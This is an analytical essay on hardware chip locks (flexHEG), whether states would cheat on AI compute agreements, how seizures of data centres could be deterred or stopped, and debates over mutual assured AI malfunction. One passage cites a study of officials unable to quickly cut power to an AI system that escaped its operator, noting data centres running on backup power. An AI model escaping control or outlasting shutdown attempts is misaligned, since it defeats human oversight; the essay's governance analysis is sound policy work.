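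Aarne and Petrie also give a condition under which nobody would cheat even if cheating guaranteed victory, but their formula is wrong. If P(W|D) is 1, the agreement holds when U(W)·(1 − P(doom)) is below 1, so P(doom) must exceed 1 − 1/U(W), not 1/U(W) as they write. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and theirs is 67%, which is too cautious. If winning is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75% and theirs is 25%, so some very unstable agreements would count as safe. The mistake does not affect the 0.74.

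Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.56, and a modest head start would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. They also concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold would be 0.68.

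In the model, other states can respond to a cheat only by joining the race, because it leaves out air strikes, sanctions and other ways of stopping one. It is therefore of little use for understanding a small host country, which could not win such a race and might fear air strikes by its neighbours more than competition from them in AI. It is more useful for comparing kinds of agreement between major powers, because the design of the locks affects how large a head start a cheat can get.

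### Why binding locks can be less stable

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to use flexHEG. In a verification agreement, the chips can run anything, but each state uses them to prove to the others what it has run. In a ruleset agreement, the chips cannot run forbidden computations, and several states must sign any change to the rules.

Locks can make a secret route more rewarding, even though a ruleset seems safer because no state can simply decide to ignore it. If a state secretly finds a flaw that unlocks all its chips, its rivals may discover this within weeks and still be unable to respond in kind, because their own chips remain locked. They would need their own way to break the locks or an agreed change to the rules. Under a verification agreement, by contrast, they could start racing the day they found out.

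Suppose the first state to cheat has a 55% chance of winning under a verification agreement, because cheating is detected quickly, but an 85% chance under a ruleset, because its rivals' compute is locked. With Aarne and Petrie's other numbers, cheating is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under the ruleset, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. The ruleset is then stable only if states put the chance of catastrophe above about 22%.

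The same effect appears in the earlier model as slower decay, because seized compute loses value partly as rivals advance. If locks slowed everyone enough to lower the decay rate from 0.05 to 0.02, the value of A's covert route would rise from 23 to 39. The value of an open seizure with a six-month delay would rise from 13 to 21, just above the value of complying. A lock that binds everyone can weaken its own deterrent effect, though the agreement may still be worthwhile because slower progress is often its purpose.

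A cheating state that also held a key could lock down its rivals' chips. In the arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe as simple and workable, a small group of major states must all sign each change to the rules, and each version of the rules expires after a few months. A state that had freed its own chips could refuse to sign the next version, and its rivals' chips would lock down when the current one expired. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend the current version, which would keep the rivals' chips running, but only under the old rules.

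They also offer three arguments on the other side. If breaking the locks takes physical work on each chip, a cheat can free its chips only gradually, so its head start will be small. Binding rules also apply to chips that a state has hidden or smuggled abroad, whereas a verification agreement needs some threat to make the owner report on them. A verification agreement can also collapse suddenly, because every state has powerful chips that it could switch to dangerous work on the same day.

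If a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, its rivals would have no time to respond, and only a lock that prevented the violation would help. Aarne and Petrie considered such a rapid advantage implausible in 2025. Overall, they expect verification to be more stable, provided it can deal with the dangers that led states to make the agreement.

Verification can backfire late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state that can see its rival nearing a decisive AI system may rush out an unsafe system of its own. It proposes sharing the winnings so that coming second is less frightening. Sharing would also help with locks, since it raises the value of complying and lowers the value of winning alone.

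### Could the other states release their own chips?

The obvious way to keep locks from holding back a cheating state's rivals is to unlock the rivals' chips as soon as someone detects the cheating. Suppose A is now a major power and one of five keyholders. If the other four can lift the limits on their own chips within days, A loses much of its advantage and may decide not to cheat in the first place.

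But if every rule change needs all five signatures, A can veto the release. The states would have to agree in advance that fewer signatures were enough. Suppose each of the other four states has an 80% chance of agreeing to a release within a month, and the chances are independent. If the release needs four signatures, all four must agree, which has a 41% chance. If it needs three, the chance is 82%.

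This difference could decide whether A cheats. Suppose A has an 85% chance of winning if its rivals stay locked and a 65% chance if they release their chips promptly. With Aarne and Petrie's numbers, A is deterred only if it thinks a prompt release is at least 55% likely. A rule requiring three signatures would deter it, but one requiring four would not.

Requiring fewer signatures makes it easier to release the rivals' chips, but it also makes it easier for a seizer to get its own chips approved. In the earlier example of a state that tried to coerce the keyholders, the chance of getting enough signatures was about 8% when the chips needed four and 35% when they needed three.

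The states could avoid this by using a separate release that worked only on listed chips outside A's control. Such a list would also matter after an open seizure, because if the others issued a general release while A was still trying to get past the locks, A could install it too and end the delay. But keyholders who can unlock some chips and leave others locked could use that power against an innocent member. Aarne and Petrie warn about this kind of discretion, and major states might refuse to join an agreement that allowed it.

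After signing the release, the others must still restart work that the rules had prohibited. Gan's model shows how much a slow restart could matter. A country six months behind secretly resumes development during a pause, and the leader restarts when it finds out. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats at the beginning but less than 6 if it cheats after two years. If the leader can restart immediately, deterring cheating remains feasible until almost month 19 of the pause. With a one-month delay in restarting, it remains feasible only until month 15, and with a two-month delay, until month 11. Gan describes these inputs as illustrative, and the model does not include locks, but a slow release would cause the same kind of delay.

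A also has to believe that the others would go through with a release. They accepted the locks because they thought unrestricted AI development was dangerous, and a release would restart it. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race and 20% if only the cheat advances, and the honest country still does better by restarting. If the chance in a two-sided race were 60%, the honest country would do better to stay paused, and its threat to restart would not be credible. A therefore has less reason to fear that its rivals will join a race when the race looks more dangerous.

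A false accusation could do a lot of harm too. A state that wanted to escape the rules might claim to have caught another cheating, and governments would have to judge secret intelligence within days. They could limit the damage by releasing chips in stages, starting with a small increase in the permitted size of training runs. But a small first stage would also do less to close A's lead.

A release does nothing until somebody discovers that A has broken its locks. A could run forbidden work inside a data centre that everyone knew about, on chips that looked untouched. Aarne and Petrie accept that a ruleset agreement would probably still need inspections and some tracking of chips. Regular proof of what the chips had run would also help, but the flaw that freed A's chips might let A fake that proof.

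## Is delay worth more before a seizure or after it has begun?

If a known lock drives some states to prepare in secret, keyholders might prefer to keep the lock secret. Country A would send in its army expecting to run the chips at once, and its engineers would then find that they could not. A secret lock would not deter a seizure, but it would still give other states time to respond.

### Two uses of the same months

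To deter A, a delay has to be known and believed, but it does not have to be real. If A's leader wrongly thinks the chips would take ten months to unlock, he holds back just as he would if it were true, and nobody learns of his mistake. After A seizes the data centre, the delay helps only if it is real, other states know about the seizure, and at least one of them acts. A's earlier beliefs no longer matter much, though A may give the chips back sooner if its engineers lose hope of unlocking them.

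The length of the delay also matters differently before and after a seizure begins. Once it has begun, each month of delay gives other states a better chance of halting it, though later months add less. With a stopping rate of 10% a month, that chance is 18% within two months, 45% within six and 70% within twelve. Deterrence depends more on whether the expected delay passes a threshold. In the earlier decision model, A goes ahead if it expects a delay of less than about five months, so a two-month lock would not deter it but would still give other states the 18% chance. Early locks, which may not hold for long against a state, could therefore be useful mainly after a seizure has begun.

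In the earlier model, a lock deters much less if the seizer expects nobody to act during the delay. Some seizers will not be deterred at all. Petrie and colleagues argue that automatic enforcement by the chips could help where conventional deterrence fails because the attacker is indifferent to punishment, as some terrorists are, or is a state powerful enough to resist it.

### Why delay counts only after detection

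Engineers who protect nuclear sites assume that a barrier helps guards stop an intruder only after someone has detected the intruder, because the guards do not respond until then. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, explains this rule in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. She treats any delay before detection as mainly a deterrent.

Suppose a thief needs two minutes to cut through a fence, four to break down a door and six to open a vault. The guards need eight minutes to arrive. If the fence has a sensor that sounds as soon as the thief touches it, he still has twelve minutes of work left and the guards catch him. With the same barriers but a sensor only on the vault, he has six minutes left when the alarm sounds and is gone before they arrive.

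Sandia's methods identify the last point on each route at which an alarm would still give the guards enough time to interrupt the intruder, and they give no credit for later alarms. EASI, one of Sandia's computer models, estimates how likely the guards are to interrupt the intruder, based on the chance of detection at each step, the remaining delay and the guards' response time.

The rule explains why secret preparation defeats a lock. In the earlier example of a covert route, A needs twelve months of secret work and another half month after the seizure. If other states notice nothing until the seizure, they have half a month to act and about a 5% chance of stopping A. If they find the laboratory after eight months and A carries on, they have four and a half months and a 36% chance. Finding the laboratory four months before the seizure helps them as much as a lock that holds four months longer.

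The value of a delay also depends on how quickly governments respond. If they need two months to agree on what to do, a six-month lock gives them only four months to act, and their chance of stopping an open seizure falls from 45% to 33%. Guards at a nuclear site have standing orders, and exercises show how long they take to arrive. Nobody has run such an exercise for five governments that hold keys to the same chips.

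### Known locks and secret locks compared

These invented numbers show how the two uses of delay combine. Suppose that without a lock, a state has a 50% chance of seizing the chips, and every seizure succeeds. A six-month lock lets others stop 45% of open seizures. If the lock is known, it also reduces the chance of an open seizure to 20%. States that go covert succeed 66% of the time, the chance in the earlier example that A stays hidden for a year and nobody stops it in the last half month.

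| Type of lock | Chance of an open seizure | Chance of a covert attempt | Chance that a state succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Secret six-month lock | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Fake lock that everyone believes in | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Known six-month lock, nobody goes covert | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Known six-month lock, half of those deterred go covert | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Known six-month lock, all of those deterred go covert | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

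The fake lock works only by deterrence, and the secret lock works only after the seizure has begun. Deterrence is worth slightly more in this example, since the fake lock lowers the chance of success by 0.30 and the secret lock by 0.23. But the fake lock deters only states that believe it is real. If half of the states it deterred discovered the bluff by secretly examining some chips, they could then seize the chips with little risk, and the chance of success would rise to about 0.35.

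The known lock is better than the secret one unless more than about 83% of the states it deters go covert. Under a secret lock, all of the deterred states would have seized the chips openly and succeeded 55% of the time. States that go covert succeed 66% of the time, so the two locks perform equally when 55/66, or about 83%, of the deterred states go covert. This break-even share does not depend on how many states the lock deters.

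Whether the known lock does as well as the secret one depends on how easily others can find a secret laboratory. If the chance of discovery rose from 3% a month to about 4.6%, covert attempts would also succeed only 55% of the time. The known lock would then do at least as well as the secret one, even if every deterred state made a covert attempt instead.

It may be too optimistic to assume that a known lock cuts open seizures from 50% to 20%, since rival armed forces do not clearly reduce coup attempts. If the lock cut them only to 40% and half of the deterred states acted covertly instead, the chance of success would be 0.25, hardly better than with a secret lock. The known lock would still prevent some open seizures, each of which would be an international crisis even if it failed.

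### Could keyholders keep a lock secret?

A secret lock is hardly compatible with shared control. Petrie and colleagues say that for all parties to trust the flexHEG design, it would have to be fully open source and auditable, and they would all have to be satisfied with how its makers secured and monitored the supply chain. A keyholder that found an undisclosed off-switch would assume that a rival had installed it to use against the keyholder.

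A government that controlled the design alone could try to hide a lock in exported chips, but buyers are already suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. If a customer did find a hidden lock, the exporter would lose sales and buyers would suspect its other chips. The first seizure would reveal even a well-hidden lock to every state.

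Keyholders have more room for secrecy outside the chip. They can publish how the lock works while hiding how they look for secret laboratories. A's engineers could then study the lock thoroughly without learning whether a colleague was an informer.

Keyholders also have to decide whether to publish test results. A good result strengthens deterrence, but states would learn from a bad one that a seizure would be quick. If keyholders published only good results, governments would take silence to mean the lock was weak. Keyholders could avoid this by committing in advance to publish a minimum delay, which could be cautious, without the details of any successful attack. If they announced six months and the lock held for twelve, the chance of a successful open seizure would fall from 0.11 to 0.06, and A would have no extra reason to prepare in secret.

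### Who would use the time?

Withholding signatures keeps seized chips locked but does not get them back. Someone has to recover them during the delay, and who is likely to do so depends on who seized them. If a small host country takes foreign-owned chips, the exporting state and its allies can freeze assets, stop trade or threaten force.

If a ruler takes domestic compute to stay in power, the people with the most reason to stop him are in the same country and may have few practical ways to do so. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem, in which American officials want to cut the electricity to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly and legally. The realistic route is through the courts, and cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop.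 In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators or other on-site power.

Opponents of a ruler would be in a worse position, because the officials who would normally enforce a court order work for him. A lock would help his opponents by stopping the chips when the licences ran out, without anyone having to reach the power supply. They would still have to remove the ruler or force him to back down before his engineers got the chips working again.

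### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A major power that seized compute on its own soil would have less to fear from frozen assets or foreign courts. The best-known proposal for stopping such a state is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The proposal covers the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and does not require locks. Its name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

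Under MAIM, sabotage might start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would be inclined to do this anyway. They want governments to make escalation more predictable by explaining what would provoke each step, allowing some inspection, and building data centres away from cities.

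MAIM and locks could work together. A lock provides the delay, and rivals who are ready to sabotage the project raise the stopping rate.

### Can sabotage do more than slow a project down?

In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that mere delay seems too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. He points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the sabotage only slowed the projects down.

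Sabotage that only slows a project can still help if others use the extra time to stop it. Suppose A has seized locked chips and needs six months to get them working. If a cyberattack adds three months, the chance that somebody stops A rises from 45% to 59%. But if nobody ever does, A eventually gets the chips working, though they may be less valuable by then.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that a state that halts its own AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the decision model, if A gets nothing from complying and loses nothing extra when others stop it, the break-even delay rises from about five months to twenty. If the value of complying is set back to 20, the break-even delay falls to about nine months. An agreement that gave A a useful share of approved computing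 would answer part of the RAND objection, because A would have something to lose.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Sabotage would slow it, and protecting its data centres would use up money it could have spent on research. If it carried on despite warnings, other governments would have clearer evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger action. These are reasons to value sabotage after a bid has begun. Hendrycks and Khoja also believe that a state which expected such a response would not make the bid, but they give no example of this happening.

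### Would rivals dare, and would they know when?

The risk of nuclear retaliation may deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

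Hendrycks and Khoja answer that military cyber units routinely prepare this kind of attack, and that governments will become more willing to accept sabotage as they understand the danger. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The comparison supports the claim that states sometimes attack a project before it is finished, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

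Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put rough numbers on the argument. He considers a case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months.
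- If both of these hold, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney multiplies these to get about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough to produce that delay, and their combined chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down. Both figures are personal judgements, not monthly stopping rates.

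*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.

Rivals also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to a state's progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Arnold fears that a government will miss a real breakthrough, and also that it will attack a harmless project by mistake. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror"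 could result because each side would watch the other so anxiously.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks the interval might be too short, and that a state could also approach the line so gradually that its rivals would have no clear moment to act. He would put the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

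An open seizure of locked chips would avoid several of these problems. Soldiers entering a data centre are a much clearer signal than a gradual improvement in AI, and rivals would have one site to deal with instead of hundreds. If the lock had a tested minimum delay, rivals would also know roughly how long they had, so they could check their intelligence and negotiate before resorting to force. They would lose these advantages if A prepared in secret. If they discovered A's laboratory, they would not know whether its engineers needed another year or had already found a flaw, so they might attack early.

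### When protection from attack also protects the seizer

More recent RAND work recommends protecting AI projects from sabotage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment that would justify a preventive attack. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI infrastructure more resilient, and does not try to restrict the pace of AI development.

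These measures might make a war over AI less likely, but they would also make a seizure harder to stop. Underground halls, spare generators and air defences protect a data centre against foreign attack, and they would still protect it after its own government had seized it. If these defences halved the stopping rate to 5% a month, a lock would have to hold for twelve months instead of six to give other states the same 45% chance of stopping the seizure.

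A promise not to attack AI projects could have a similar effect. Unless the promise excluded seized compute, a government that took locked chips could expect its engineers to work on them without being attacked.
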